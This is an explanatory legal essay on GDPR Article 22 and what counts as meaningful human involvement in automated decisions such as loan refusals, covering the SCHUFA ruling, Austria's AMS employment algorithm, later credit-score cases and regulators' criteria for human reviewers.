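# Meaningful Human Involvement When the Reviewer Cannot Second-Guess the AI

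## What Article 22 of the GDPR says about automated decisions

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main law on personal data, restricts decisions about people that computers make without real human involvement. The law, formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), has applied since May 2018. Article 22 concerns decisions with serious consequences, such as refusing someone credit or a job, and allows organisations to automate them fully on only three grounds. It covers only decisions "based solely on automated processing", so an organisation's decisions fall outside the article if a person plays a real part in them. Lawyers and regulators call this meaningful human involvement, a phrase that does not appear in Article 22.

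Suppose a bank receives a loan application online. Its system compares the applicant's income, debts and payment history with earlier borrowers' records, estimates the chance that she will fail to repay, and recommends refusal. An employee must confirm the recommendation before the refusal goes out. Whether Article 22 applies to that refusal depends on what the employee does before confirming it.

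### The rule and its terms

Paragraph 1 gives every person the "right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for her or affects her in a similarly significant way. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the EU split this into three conditions that must all hold: there is a decision, it rests solely on automated processing, and it has legal or similarly significant effects. The Court also held that the paragraph prohibits such decisions in principle, so an organisation can breach it even if nobody claims the right or complains. This matters a good deal to the applicant, who will seldom know how the bank reached its answer.

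The controller must comply with Article 22. The controller is whoever decides why and how the personal data are used, which here is the bank. The employee is not a controller, and neither is a software firm that only runs the scoring system on the bank's instructions.

The GDPR does not define "decision". The Court reads the word broadly, and in that 2023 case, which concerned the German credit agency SCHUFA, it held that even a credit score can count as a decision when a lender draws strongly on it. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, gives two examples in its draft guidance on the British version of the law, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). When a business accepts only certain payment cards, the terminal just applies a decision the business has already made. But a lettings platform makes a decision about a person when it weighs their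 letting history, landlord ratings and payment behaviour and then blocks the lease. The legal scholar Bygrave drew a similar line under the GDPR's predecessor in *Minding the machine* (2000). A bank that refuses cash because the account is empty falls outside the rule, while one that refuses after an automated analysis of the customer's payment history falls within it.

That second kind of refusal involves profiling, which the GDPR defines as automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their economic situation, health, reliability or behaviour. The Article 29 Working Party, which was the joint advisory body of Europe's data protection authorities, gave examples in its *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017). A firm that sorts its customers by age to get an overview of them is not profiling, because it draws no conclusion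 about any individual. A fine based only on a speed camera's evidence is an automated decision without profiling, but if the amount depends on the driver's habits over time, the decision is based on profiling. The bank's estimate that this applicant will default is clearly profiling, because it is inferred from how similar people behaved. Article 22 restricts how the bank may use that estimate but does not forbid making it.

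A decision has a legal effect if it changes someone's legal rights or status. The European Commission's *Are there restrictions on the use of automated decision-making?* gives the right to vote as an example, and the UK regulator adds visas, tax liabilities and fines. A refused loan fits this description badly: according to the lawyer Thomas Helbing, in *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)*, the prevailing view is that declining to make a contract leaves a person's legal position where it was. The refusal comes in through the words "similarly significantly affects". Recital 71 of the GDPR names the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. (Recitals are the numbered paragraphs of a law's preamble, which guide courts in reading the articles but impose no duties of their own.)

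Film recommendations on a streaming service usually fall below Article 22's threshold of a legal or similarly significant effect. The status of software that screens job applicants is less settled. Helbing thinks pre-selection generally falls below the threshold too, because it only prepares a later human decision, whereas the UK regulator counts recruiting without meaningful human involvement as significant. The regulator's reading fits better with recital 71, which mentions "e-recruiting practices without any human intervention", and with the fact that candidates whom the software screens out never reach the later human decision.

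Helbing also holds that the prohibition covers only adverse decisions, so the bank could approve loans automatically and consider Article 22 only when it refuses one. Bygrave took much the same view of the older rule, but he noted that a customer may be content with an automatic offer that is worse than the one she would have received if the program had considered her circumstances.

### Exceptions, safeguards and sensitive data

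Paragraph 2 lifts the prohibition in three situations. The first, and the natural one for a bank to rely on, is when the decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person. The breadth of this exception depends on what has to be necessary. Helbing reads it as requiring that the decision be necessary, but not its automation. A bank must decide whether to lend before it can lend, so on this reading it can use the exception even if an employee could do the work by hand. That makes the exception very broad, since almost every contract requires somebody to decide whether to enter into it. If the automation also had to be necessary, a bank whose staff already look at applications would struggle to qualify.

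The second situation is that EU or national law authorises the decision and lays down safeguards. Germany, for instance, has a provision for automated decisions on insurance benefits. The third situation is that the person explicitly consents. Helbing argues that this consent must refer specifically to full automation, and that it is not freely given if the applicant has to accept the automated procedure to get the service. A bank that relies on consent therefore needs another procedure for people who refuse, which will probably involve an employee.

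Even if one of these exceptions applies, the bank still needs a legal basis under Article 6 of the GDPR, as it would for any use of personal data.

Under paragraph 3, a bank that relies on contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. Where a national law is the ground, that law must supply the safeguards, and the Court has held that they must include at least the same rights. Recital 71 goes further than the article. It adds an explanation of the decision reached and advises against applying such measures to children. It also calls on controllers to use appropriate mathematical or statistical procedures, correct inaccurate data, keep the risk of error low and prevent discriminatory effects. A bank could meet all of these last demands, which concern the quality of the system, without an employee ever looking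 at a file.

Paragraph 4 restricts the use of special categories of data, which include data revealing ethnic origin, political opinions, religion, trade union membership or health. Even a decision that falls under one of the exceptions may not be based on such data unless the person has explicitly consented to its use or a law permits it for reasons of substantial public interest. In either case, the controller must have suitable protections in place. A lender can use such data unintentionally, for example if its system reads account transactions that include union dues or payments to a clinic.

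### A person before the decision, or a person after it

The employee confirms the refusal before the bank has made its decision on the application. If that employee really considers the application and could change the outcome, the decision is not based solely on automated processing, and Article 22 does not apply. The Working Party's guidelines compare two online loans. In the first, a human decides whether to lend based on a machine-produced profile. In the second, an algorithm decides and the customer receives the result automatically, "without any prior and meaningful assessment by a human". The prohibition covers only the second loan.

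Human intervention under paragraph 3 comes after the automated decision. Once the bank has lawfully decided by machine under one of the exceptions, the applicant can ask for a person to look at the case. As Helbing explains, she can demand a serious re-assessment, but the refusal stands if the reviewer confirms it on the merits. The bank has to hear what she submits, and a choice among pre-written statements is not enough.

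So the same bank, with the same system and perhaps the same employee, is in a much easier legal position if the employee's involvement before the decision is real. It then needs no exception, and it doesn't have to give the applicant a second look because, as Helbing puts it, the right to human intervention is "without object". The special limit on sensitive data in paragraph 4 doesn't apply either, though Article 9, the general restriction on such data, still does.

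Some disclosure duties may also no longer apply. Articles 13 to 15 require controllers to tell people that automated decision-making exists and to give them meaningful information about its logic and consequences, "at least" where Article 22 applies. Agence Europe's *A clear explanation must accompany any decision* reports the Court's February 2025 judgment on an Austrian telephone operator that had refused a customer a contract after an automated credit assessment. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of how the decision was made. According to Helbing, the explanation must let the person understand which of her data the controller used and how. If a bank's employee really made the decision, the bank can argue that it owes no such explanation.

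The rest of the GDPR still applies, including the duty in Article 5 to be able to demonstrate compliance, so a bank that says its employees review applications should expect to have to show that they do. The EU's newer consumer credit directive also narrows the gap left by Article 22. As the European Parliament summarises it, the right to human intervention arises whenever a creditworthiness assessment "involves" automated processing, a much lower bar than Article 22's "solely".

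Human intervention after an automated decision takes an employee's time only when an applicant asks for it, while involvement beforehand takes time on every refusal. This gives a bank an incentive to have staff click "confirm" and call it a review, which would save nearly as much as full automation and also avoid the rules on automation. But lawyers call such a review a rubber stamp and do not accept it as human involvement. Helbing says the employee must have a margin of decision and must also exercise it.

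The UK amended its version of Article 22 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The outright restrictions now apply mainly to sensitive data, but significant automated decisions in general still require safeguards. The amended text also defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement", making the regulators' phrase part of the law.

The European Commission's "Digital Omnibus" package of November 2025 included changes to the GDPR (Addleshaw Goddard, 2026). AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of the Austrian Chamber of Labour, objected that the Commission wanted to move away from the general ban. The member states seem to have been reluctant. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) went to delegations on 20 February, and the digital rights network EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that the changes to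 the structure of Article 22 appeared to have been dropped from the Council's draft.

### Where the rule came from

The idea behind Article 22 is almost four decades older than the GDPR. Bygrave traces it to France's data protection act of 1978, which barred courts from relying at all on automatic processing that described a person's profile or personality in decisions that appraised human conduct. Government bodies and private firms could use such processing, but not as the sole basis for a decision. The act also let people know and dispute the data and logic that an organisation used against them. Portugal and Spain adopted similar provisions in the early 1990s, and the EU adopted the weaker French rule for government bodies and firms, with its word "solely", in Article 15 of its 1995 Data Protection Directive.

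Bygrave quotes two reasons the Commission gave while that directive was in draft. In 1990, it wrote that individuals have an interest in taking part in decisions that matter to them, and that an institution deciding on a person's "data shadow" alone would deprive her of any influence. In 1992, it warned that the output of increasingly sophisticated software has "an apparently objective and incontrovertible character", and that a human decision-maker may give it too much weight, "thus abdicating his own responsibilities". On lending, the Commission said a bank could grant loans on an automatic assessment alone, but after a negative score it might, for example, defer its final answer until it had carried out a "flesh and blood" study of the case.

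Bygrave doubted that Article 15 would do much in practice because it applied only if a series of conditions all held, and he compared it to a house of cards. He also saw that if "solely" were read strictly, the article would cover nothing, since people write the programs. He concluded that it must also cover a decision that bears a person's name but that nobody actively assessed before it became official. *The Right Not to be Subject to Automated Decisions Based on Profiling*, a later critical analysis of Article 22, finds that its protection appears stronger than that of Article 15, though with some doubts.

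The word "apparently" matters in the 1992 warning, which was about software that looked more reliable than it was and an official who should have known better. With such a system, the bank employee's job is clearly to catch the refusals it gets wrong. But suppose the bank has checked thousands of past applications and found that the system predicted who would repay more accurately than its employees did. The employee must still confirm or reject each refusal, and whenever she departs from the recommendation, she will more likely than not make the outcome worse. What can her involvement then consist of, if it is to be more than a rubber stamp?

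## The SCHUFA ruling: when a score counts as the decision

In its 2023 ruling on the credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice of the EU held that a credit agency makes an automated decision when it calculates a person's score, if the lender who receives the score "draws strongly" on it. The court focused on the score, whereas lawyers usually test human involvement by looking at what the employee did. On the court's view, a bank employee who signs the refusal afterwards may only be confirming a decision that already exists.

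The ruling was the Court's first on Article 22. The Court did not explain what it means to draw strongly on a score, so national courts have since had to work that out.

### The refused loan

SCHUFA is a private German company that informs its business customers about people's creditworthiness. Its scores estimate how likely a person is to behave in a certain way, such as repaying a loan, by assuming that she will act as people with similar characteristics have. A woman whom the court papers call OQ applied for a loan, and the lender turned her down after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to show her the data it held and to erase entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score, 85.96 per cent according to Nathan Genicot in Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), and outlined its method, but it cited trade secrecy in refusing to disclose which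 factors it had used and how much weight it gave each one.

SCHUFA also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions about contracts. If that was right, calculating a score was only preparation for someone else's decision, and Article 22 did not apply to SCHUFA. OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse in October 2018. The commissioner rejected the complaint in June 2020, and OQ appealed to the Administrative Court in Wiesbaden.

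The Wiesbaden judges doubted SCHUFA's account because they found that, in practice, the score normally determines whether and how a lender will contract with someone, and that a bank refuses a consumer's loan application "in almost all cases" when the score is insufficient. They also saw a gap in the law. If only the lender had made a decision, OQ could not demand an explanation of the score's logic from SCHUFA, and the lender could not supply one because SCHUFA had never shared that logic.

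In October 2021, the Wiesbaden court asked the Court of Justice whether calculating the score was itself a decision under Article 22. In this procedure, called a preliminary reference, the Court of Justice interprets EU law and the national court then decides the case. Because the Court of Justice does not investigate the facts, it did not examine how German banks use SCHUFA scores and took the words "in almost all cases" from the Wiesbaden court.

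### How the Court reached its answer

The Court of Justice of the EU considered the three conditions of Article 22 in turn. It read "decision" broadly enough to cover a credit score because the article covers acts that significantly affect a person as well as acts that change her legal position, and because under recital 71 a decision "may include a measure".

The Court dealt with "solely", the word on which the idea of human involvement depends, in a single paragraph. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was profiling, and the Wiesbaden court had described the calculation as automated in its question, so the Court treated the condition as met. It applied the word to the making of the score, in which no person takes part, and did not consider what anyone at the bank had done before refusing the loan.

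The Court considered the lender's conduct only when assessing the score's effects. Since the lender drew strongly on the score, and a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases, the Court found that the score affected OQ at least significantly. The score played "a determining role" in the granting of credit, so establishing it was itself a decision. Genicot notes in a Verfassungsblog article that the Court seems to have swapped two questions. It would have been more natural to consider the lender's reliance when asking whether the score was a decision, and to treat the refusal of credit as the significant effect.

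The Court supported this reading with the purpose of the article. Where one firm passes a score to another, it saw a risk of circumvention if only the lender's act could count as a decision, because the restrictions would not cover the agency's calculation even though it was automated and largely settled the outcome. The Court also agreed with the Wiesbaden court that the applicant would have nobody to get an explanation from. Because it read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, SCHUFA's scoring was unlawful unless one of the exceptions covered it.

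Those exceptions fit a credit agency badly. SCHUFA has no contract with the people it scores. In *Key takeaways from the CJEU's recent automated decision-making rulings*, a commentary for a privacy professionals' association, Bird & Bird lawyers Ruth Boardman and Nils Lölfing write that an agency could still argue that the score is necessary for the contract between the consumer and the lender. The wording of Article 22 leaves room for this because it refers to a contract with "a data controller", not with the controller who makes the decision. The two lawyers, like Helbing, doubt that an applicant could consent freely.

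That leaves national law. Germany's Federal Data Protection Act has a provision on scoring, paragraph 31, which requires a scientifically recognised statistical method and relevant data, and forbids scores calculated from addresses alone. But the Wiesbaden judges pointed out that the provision regulates only the use of a score, not its calculation, and they seriously doubted that it was compatible with the GDPR. The Court of Justice left them to decide whether it was, but added that if it was not, SCHUFA would have no legal basis and would automatically be in breach of Article 22.

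When the agency's score counts as the decision, the applicant has a right to human intervention from the agency, which is the controller for that decision. An agency employee can correct the data or reconsider the score, but cannot grant the loan. If the bank's refusal also counts as an automated decision, the applicant has the same right against the bank. The Court mentioned that possibility but did not rule on it.

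### How much reliance is too much

The Court's answer applies where a third party draws strongly on the score. The Court gave no percentage or list of signs for identifying strong reliance, and it did not describe any review by the lender that would take the score outside Article 22. MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling*, a short commentary, reads the judgment as sending the case back to the German court to establish, among other things, whether the score had played a determining role. The Court's express instructions concerned only German law. Still, its answer depends on strong reliance, so a national court that found weak reliance would have no reason to apply it.

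German was the language of the case, and the German judgment uses the same word, *maßgeblich*, where the English version has "draws strongly" in one place and "a determining role" in another. The word means something like "decisive" or "authoritative". An English reader might think that a lender draws strongly on a score whenever it gives the score a lot of weight. The German suggests that the score has to determine the outcome, although other factors may contribute.

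Before the judges decided, Advocate General Priit Pikamäe proposed that Article 22 should apply where the lender, "in accordance with consistent practice", draws strongly on the score. (An advocate general is a member of the Court who proposes a solution that the judges are free to reject.) Cloisters' *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*, an analysis by three barristers at a London chambers, quotes that phrase. It was not in the question from Wiesbaden, and the Court left it out of its answer.

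With the phrase included, the natural question would be how the lender usually treats scores. A lender that normally looked into each case but refused one applicant purely because of her score would arguably fall outside the rule. Without the phrase, a single instance of strong reliance could be enough for the rule to apply. The omission may not have been deliberate, however, since the fact the Court relied on was itself a consistent practice.

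Commentators disagreed about how far the ruling reaches. Boardman and Lölfing thought it an overstatement to say that it affects all providers of predictive AI tools. On their reading, a score falls outside Article 22 if lenders attach significant weight to other factors. They also questioned the judgment's factual premise, because credit agencies typically instruct lenders by contract not to decide on the score alone. That argument is weaker than it looks, because a contract term shows what the agency asked the lender to do, whereas the Wiesbaden court had made a finding about what lenders did.

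The barristers at Cloisters read the judgment much more widely. They think Article 22 applies whenever automatically generated information significantly influences a decision, so it may also cover firms that supply merely "advisory" scores, and they expected the reasoning to apply in fields such as health insurance. But "significantly influences" is a lower threshold than the Court's. A score that changed a lender's decision in one case out of five would significantly influence its lending without playing a determining role in it.

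In her *Introductory Note to Case C-634/21, OQ v. Land Hessen (C.J.E.U.)*, the privacy lawyer Angela Maria Noguera recalls that companies had believed they could avoid Article 22 by placing a person at the end of the process, even if that person relied heavily on the score. She argues that this no longer works after the ruling. Her account of the facts includes a bank employee who analysed the score and took the final decision, though the Court mentioned no such employee. Her conclusion is a reasonable inference from the Court's reasoning, but the Court did not have to rule on a case in which a person had actually examined the application.

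Making the status of a score depend on its use is also difficult in practice. The same score could be a decision when one bank applies a fixed cut-off and mere information when another weighs it among several factors. As Genicot observes in his Verfassungsblog article, the agency has to tell people about automated decision-making before it processes their data, when it cannot yet know how a bank will use the score. He suggests treating every credit agency score as a decision, and points to the United States, where agencies must disclose scores and the main factors that lowered them regardless of how anyone uses them. This would make the law easier to apply, but it would also restrict scores that don't determine any outcome. Hoffmann (2023), in *Datenschutzrechtliche Grenzen für das „Scoring“*, adds that even a lender that doesn't rely decisively on the score has no clear way to prove it.

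### The Austrian employment service

Two weeks after the SCHUFA ruling, Austria's Supreme Administrative Court applied it to a system whose users were required, at least on paper, to use their own judgment. The case concerned the Arbeitsmarktservice, the country's public employment service, which had been developing a statistical model called AMAS since 2016. The model estimated how likely a job-seeker was to be in work for a certain number of days within a given period. It used ten kinds of data, including age group, gender, education, health impairments, caring duties and previous career, and sorted people into groups with high, medium or low prospects. It did not consider motivation, debts, addiction or housing.

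Advisers were to use the model in every case from January 2021. Under the service's guidelines, they had to discuss the result with the job-seeker, record any disagreement, and make the final classification themselves. The service also trained them not to accept the result without question. In August 2020, Austria's data protection authority nonetheless banned the system from the start of 2021 unless the service could show a suitable legal basis. It argued that internal guidelines did not bind the service towards job-seekers, and that consultations had become so short that advisers might routinely adopt the computed value. The Federal Administrative Court lifted the ban that December because the final decision lay with the advisers.

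The Supreme Administrative Court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2023), overturned that judgment. It reasoned that the lender in the SCHUFA case had also had the final say, yet the score still counted as the decision. If the model's output was decisive for a job-seeker's group, it was an automated decision, and a possibly "purely formal" separation between the calculation and the classification made no difference. The guidelines and training might show that the classification did not rest *exclusively* on the model, but they did not rule out that the model was *decisive*. The lower court had not established which other factors advisers considered, or to what extent, so the judges sent the case back.

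This judgment goes further than the SCHUFA ruling by applying the reliance test within a single organisation. SCHUFA and the lender were separate firms, and the Court of Justice had stressed the danger of a gap in protection between them. Boardman and Lölfing thought that cases without this gap might be decided differently. The Arbeitsmarktservice had developed the model and employed the advisers, so it held all the information, but the Verwaltungsgerichtshof still applied the test. A bank that scores its applicants with its own system therefore cannot count on the SCHUFA ruling being limited to outside agencies, at least in Austria.

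On 1 September 2025, the Federal Administrative Court again ruled in favour of the employment service. PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22* reports that the court found no breach because advisers retained meaningful decision-making authority and could override the model's assessment. Eurofound's *Austrian court BVwG rules Public Employment Service AMS algorithm complies with GDPR* (2025) also gives the advisers' authority as a key point. The higher court had wanted to know how much weight advisers gave to anything besides the model's assessment. If only their authority to override it counted, the ruling is hard to reconcile with the higher court's instructions, because advisers had that authority all along. The ban had effectively shut the system down, so the judges presumably had little evidence of how often advisers would have departed from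 the model in ordinary use.

The victory came too late to help the service. VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm* reports that the service had already had to delete all the data and that the project was over for good. The litigation has nonetheless become a reference point for the public sector. Ferrari Zumbini and Monaco (2025) use it to examine what counts as an automated decision when public authorities adopt such systems for efficiency and objectivity.

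### Credit scores in the courts since 2023

OQ largely won when the case returned to Wiesbaden. PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers* reports that the Administrative Court found SCHUFA had violated her right of access by not explaining the specific factors and weights behind her score of 85.96 per cent. The court ordered the data protection authority to make SCHUFA disclose more than the generic explanations it had been giving.

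Other claimants have had to show that someone relied on their score, and courts have disagreed about how. The headnote of the Bayreuth regional court's *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025) sets out a rebuttable presumption that a score decisively influenced a firm's decision if the firm pays for the credit agency's services. This is a sensible way to allocate the burden of proof, because the claimant cannot see how the firm made its decision. But payment is weak evidence of decisive influence, since lenders also buy information that they use as one factor among many. Other German judges have insisted on examining reliance case by case, and have concluded that Article 22 provides no basis for a general injunction against scoring.

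The Austrian judges have become stricter about what a claimant must prove. In a case decided on 11 June 2026, a man had asked a credit agency for information about his data. A mail-order company had looked up his score in 2019. Such companies check scores before letting customers pay by invoice or in instalments, and a bad score could lead to an automatic refusal. The lower court thought that was enough. The agency appealed, asking whether it could suffice that it might have contributed to an automated decision "somehow, somewhere, at some time".

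The Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026) agreed that it could not. The lower court had not established that the company had made a particular decision about this man, so nobody could say whether the score had decisively influenced one. A general finding that the score was a decisive factor in how the agency's customers dealt with people was not enough. The court followed its own rulings from December 2025, January 2026 and May 2026, and described the case law as settled.

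Their position has a sound basis in the wording of Article 22, which protects a person from a decision, not from the existence of a score. But it is awkward for someone who wants the information to find out whether a score was behind a refusal. Before she is entitled to the information, she must show that she was refused and that the refusal relied on a score. The Bayreuth presumption would help her show reliance, but only if she can identify a decision.

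The Court of Justice ruled on automated credit checks again in February 2025, in the case of the Austrian telephone customer, but that judgment was about the explanation a controller must give. In June 2026, the Austrian judges were still using the SCHUFA ruling's test for reliance.

### Refusals at 60, 90 and 99 per cent

A bank's employees might confirm 60, 90 or 99 of every 100 recommendations to refuse a loan. The share they confirm can be called the follow rate. The SCHUFA judgment gives no figure for it, and the closest it comes is the phrase "almost all cases", which describes how often a poor score ended in refusal.

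A follow rate of 99 per cent is clearly "almost all cases". If the recommendation rests on an outside agency's score, the judgment directly supports treating the score itself as an automated decision, which the agency needs an exception to produce. The Court of Justice has not ruled on banks that score applicants themselves, but the Verwaltungsgerichtshof's reasoning leads to the same result. In either case, it is not enough for the bank to reply that its employee had the last word.

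At 90 per cent, the judgment supports no firm answer. Nine refusals out of ten might be "almost all", and the Court read Article 22 broadly to prevent circumvention. But the employees gave ten applicants loans against the system's recommendation, so they can depart from it. A court would probably want to know why those ten succeeded. If the employees had looked into all 100 applications and found reasons to approve ten, the bank would have a respectable case. If the ten were customers whose branch manager had telephoned to complain, the score would still have decided the other 90 applications.

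If employees follow the score's recommendation 60 per cent of the time, nothing in the judgment supports treating the score as the decision on that rate alone, since it is hard to describe a recommendation rejected four times out of ten as playing a determining role. But the Court set no lower limit, so the rate doesn't guarantee that the bank is outside Article 22 either. Suppose the employees confirm every recommended refusal below a certain score without opening the file and examine only the rest. If sixty applicants fall below that line and the employees approve all forty above it, the follow rate is 60 per cent, but the score alone decided the sixty refusals. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof asks about the concrete decision on the person who complains, so an average over all applicants would not help the bank against one of the sixty.

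A high follow rate can also overstate the system's influence, because employees may agree with a recommendation without relying on it. If they would refuse 85 of the same 100 applications without seeing any recommendation, and 90 after seeing the recommendations, the system has added only five refusals on balance. Another bank's employees might refuse 20 on their own and 60 with the system's recommendations. Their follow rate would be much lower, but the system would have added 40 refusals on balance. The Court of Justice had no reason to separate agreement from reliance, because the Wiesbaden court had found that a poor score "leads" to refusal, which describes the score as a cause. A bank that wanted to contest reliance would need evidence of what its employees decide without the score, for example from a sample of applications they assess before seeing it. It would also need records of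 the other factors they considered and how often these changed the result, which the Austrian judges found missing.

The Court's test is how strongly the lender relies on the score, whatever the reason. The Court did not consider whether SCHUFA's scores were accurate, and accuracy is not part of the test. A bank has better grounds for following a system that predicts repayment well, so it will tend to follow the system more often as its predictions improve. A more accurate system is therefore more likely to fall under Article 22, even if the employees who follow it have read every file.

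## What regulators ask of a human reviewer

Data protection regulators judge human involvement mainly by looking at the reviewer, the person who checks the system's output on an individual case. They ask whether she may change the outcome, what she knows, which data she sees, when she looks at the case, how long she has, and what the organisation records. These criteria are separate from the SCHUFA ruling's test of reliance, so a bank can do well on them and still fail that test.

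### Where the criteria come from

The criteria developed from a few sentences in guidelines that the Article 29 Working Party issued in 2017 and revised in February 2018. The Working Party wrote that a controller cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement, and that any oversight must be meaningful "rather than just a token gesture". The reviewer should have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. The controller should also describe the human involvement, and the stage at which it takes place, in its data protection impact assessment, the written risk analysis that the GDPR requires before high-risk uses of personal data. The European Data Protection Board, which succeeded the Working Party in 2018, endorsed the guidelines.

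The Dutch regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, has done the most to turn these sentences into something an organisation can use. In March 2025 it issued a consultation draft, *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), with examples and long lists of questions about the reviewer, the technology, the process and its governance. It released the final version on 23 July 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*. In its press release, *Better decision-making with AI* (2025), the regulator names the same four headings and explains that the guidance does not settle when an outcome counts as a "decision" or when it affects someone substantially.

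Spain's regulator, the AEPD, recommends in *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions* that organisations examine the reviewer's authority, competence, capacity, diligence and independence. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how the EU's own institutions use personal data, published a long report, *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making*, in September 2025. The report disclaims any legal interpretation and concentrates on what makes oversight work. In May 2026 the EDPS published a self-assessment list for the EU institutions, *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*. Article 14 of the EU AI Act separately requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems.

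Article 22A of the UK GDPR defines a decision as solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying this definition must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling. The article does not specify whether extensive profiling counts for or against meaningful involvement. In its draft guidance of 31 March 2026, the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, treats extensive profiling as a warning sign, because profiling is often complex and a reviewer may struggle to explain the outcome fully or to challenge it. On this reading, a bank that refuses loans based on an estimated risk of default needs stronger evidence of human involvement than an employer whose system only counts late arrivals.

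The consultation on that draft closed on 29 May 2026 (ICO, 2026). The text was still a draft in June, and the ICO plans to withdraw its older guidance once the new version is final (ICO, *Automated decision-making, including profiling*, 2026). None of these documents binds a court, but they show what a regulator is likely to ask a controller during an investigation.

### Authority and timing

Authority means that the reviewer can change the outcome in practice as well as on paper. The EDPS wants the task description to state that operators may override the system, and it wants the override command to be easy to reach. It also wants operators to be able to halt the whole system, without fear of reprisal, if they suspect a wider fault.

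In one of the ICO's examples of meaningful involvement, a clocking-in system flags an employee who has been late a set number of times. The HR manager reviews the data and then decides to issue a warning. The example is weak because the manager apparently looks only at what the system collected, but the decision is clearly the manager's.

Poland's public employment offices show that a reviewer's authority to override an algorithm can exist only on paper. Between 2014 and 2019, the offices used an algorithm that sorted job-seekers into three categories, each with a different level of support. Advisers could override the category, but some local managers discouraged or prohibited this because they feared scrutiny from above, as the EDPS recounts. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens adds that the handbook stated that the system recorded every change advisers made. One adviser recalled a trainer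 warning staff not to correct profiles, because the ministry would check and they would have to explain themselves. Advisers rarely changed the algorithm's result.

Under the AEPD's criterion of independence, as the law firm Hogan Lovells summarises it, the controller should ask whether pressure from inside or outside the organisation keeps the reviewer from questioning the output. The Dutch regulator says an employer should not punish a reviewer for an honest mistake, because punishment discourages her from departing from the algorithm, but the employer must still be able to check the quality of her work.

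The reviewer must also look at the case before the decision takes effect, as a bank employee does when she reads an application before the refusal goes out. The ICO's draft describes another bank, whose system sets credit limits in real time from spending habits and past repayments. Its staff look at a case only if the customer challenges the result, which is too late. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2025) applied the same principle in an August letter to the Dutch tax administration, stating that if a system selects someone as a risk, significant consequences may follow only after meaningful human intervention.

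The ICO also doesn't count the work of people who design or build a system as human involvement, because they finish long before anyone decides about a particular person. It doesn't count merely typing in the data either. This excludes the people who chose the data, tested the predictions and set the threshold for refusal, who may have influenced the quality of the refusals far more than the employee who confirms them. The distinction is a little odd, because in its payment card example the ICO treats a person who writes a simple rule about which cards to accept as having decided every case under that rule, yet it doesn't treat a person who builds a predictive model as having decided any.

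The ICO expects the reviewer to apply its criteria to every decision, not just in spot checks, because otherwise some people's decisions get no human involvement. The EDPS sees a use for sampling where an organisation makes too many decisions to review each one, but points out that the reviewer then usually sees a decision only after it has taken effect. Errors affecting people outside the sample may go unnoticed.

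Article 22 applies to the decision about each applicant, so if a bank reviews only a sample of refusals, no person has taken part in the others. A bank with a very accurate system may find this rule frustrating, because it could learn most of what it needs to know about the system's errors from a well-chosen sample of a few hundred files, probably more than it would from hurried confirmations of every refusal.

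### Data, knowledge and skill

The Working Party requires the reviewer to consider all the relevant data. According to the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, this can include facts that the algorithm never processed, such as something the person affected has since explained. The reviewer should have room to decide whether such facts matter. Without that room, the decision may still count as solely automated.

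In one of its examples, an algorithm flags a warehouse employee as an underperformer for clocking in late. A manager who notices a dentist's appointment in the calendar that day is using the kind of information the criterion is about. In another, an algorithm treats a huge sum as a sign of fraud when someone has misplaced a comma. By contrast, a reviewer who sees only a risk score of 0.5, with no indication of what went into it or how other people scored, has almost nothing to consider. The order of the information also matters, because a reviewer who first reads "potential fraudster" will tend to interpret everything after it as evidence of fraud.

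More data does not always improve a review, though. A system may use thousands of data points, more than anyone could weigh in a reasonable time. Asking the person affected for more information can burden her, and the GDPR requires controllers to use no more personal data than they need. So the controller has to choose what the reviewer sees and be able to justify the choice.

The meaning of "competence" is less clear, because regulators use the word for several abilities. In the ICO's draft, it mostly means understanding the system. The reviewer should be "suitably trained and qualified to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations, and risks". According to *New ICO guidance on ADM*, by the law firm Slaughter and May, the ICO puts more emphasis on the reviewer's capacity than it used to. The EDPS adds knowledge of the field. A reviewer of AI-read medical scans may need to know radiology,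 and a reviewer of mortgage credit scores may need to know finance. In the Hogan Lovells summary of the Spanish criteria, competence means the power to modify the outcome, and knowledge comes under training.

The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens wants reviewers to know the field and the system, and to be able to find the system's errors. It asks whether they could make the decision without the algorithm, whether they know how its result changes when an input changes and how often it is wrong, and whether they can recognise an output that is probably incorrect. The EDPS wants organisations to test operators without the system from time to time, and to insert false results to see whether operators notice. Both regulators treat finding errors as a large part of why reviewers need this knowledge, but no regulator sets a share of errors that a reviewer must catch.

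A loan officer who could work out from the file whether an applicant can afford the repayments clearly knows the field well enough, while a temporary worker hired to clear a backlog, who has never assessed a loan, does not. But the same loan officer might not understand the system. She would understand it if she knew, for instance, that it treats a short credit history as a risk, and so checked whether the applicant had recently moved from abroad. Judges and police officers in the Basque Country have used a tool that estimates the risk of severe violence by a partner. They presumably knew their own fields well, but according to the EDPS they often lacked the training to interpret the tool's scores and were unsure how to use them, and in some cases they followed its recommendation without evaluating it.

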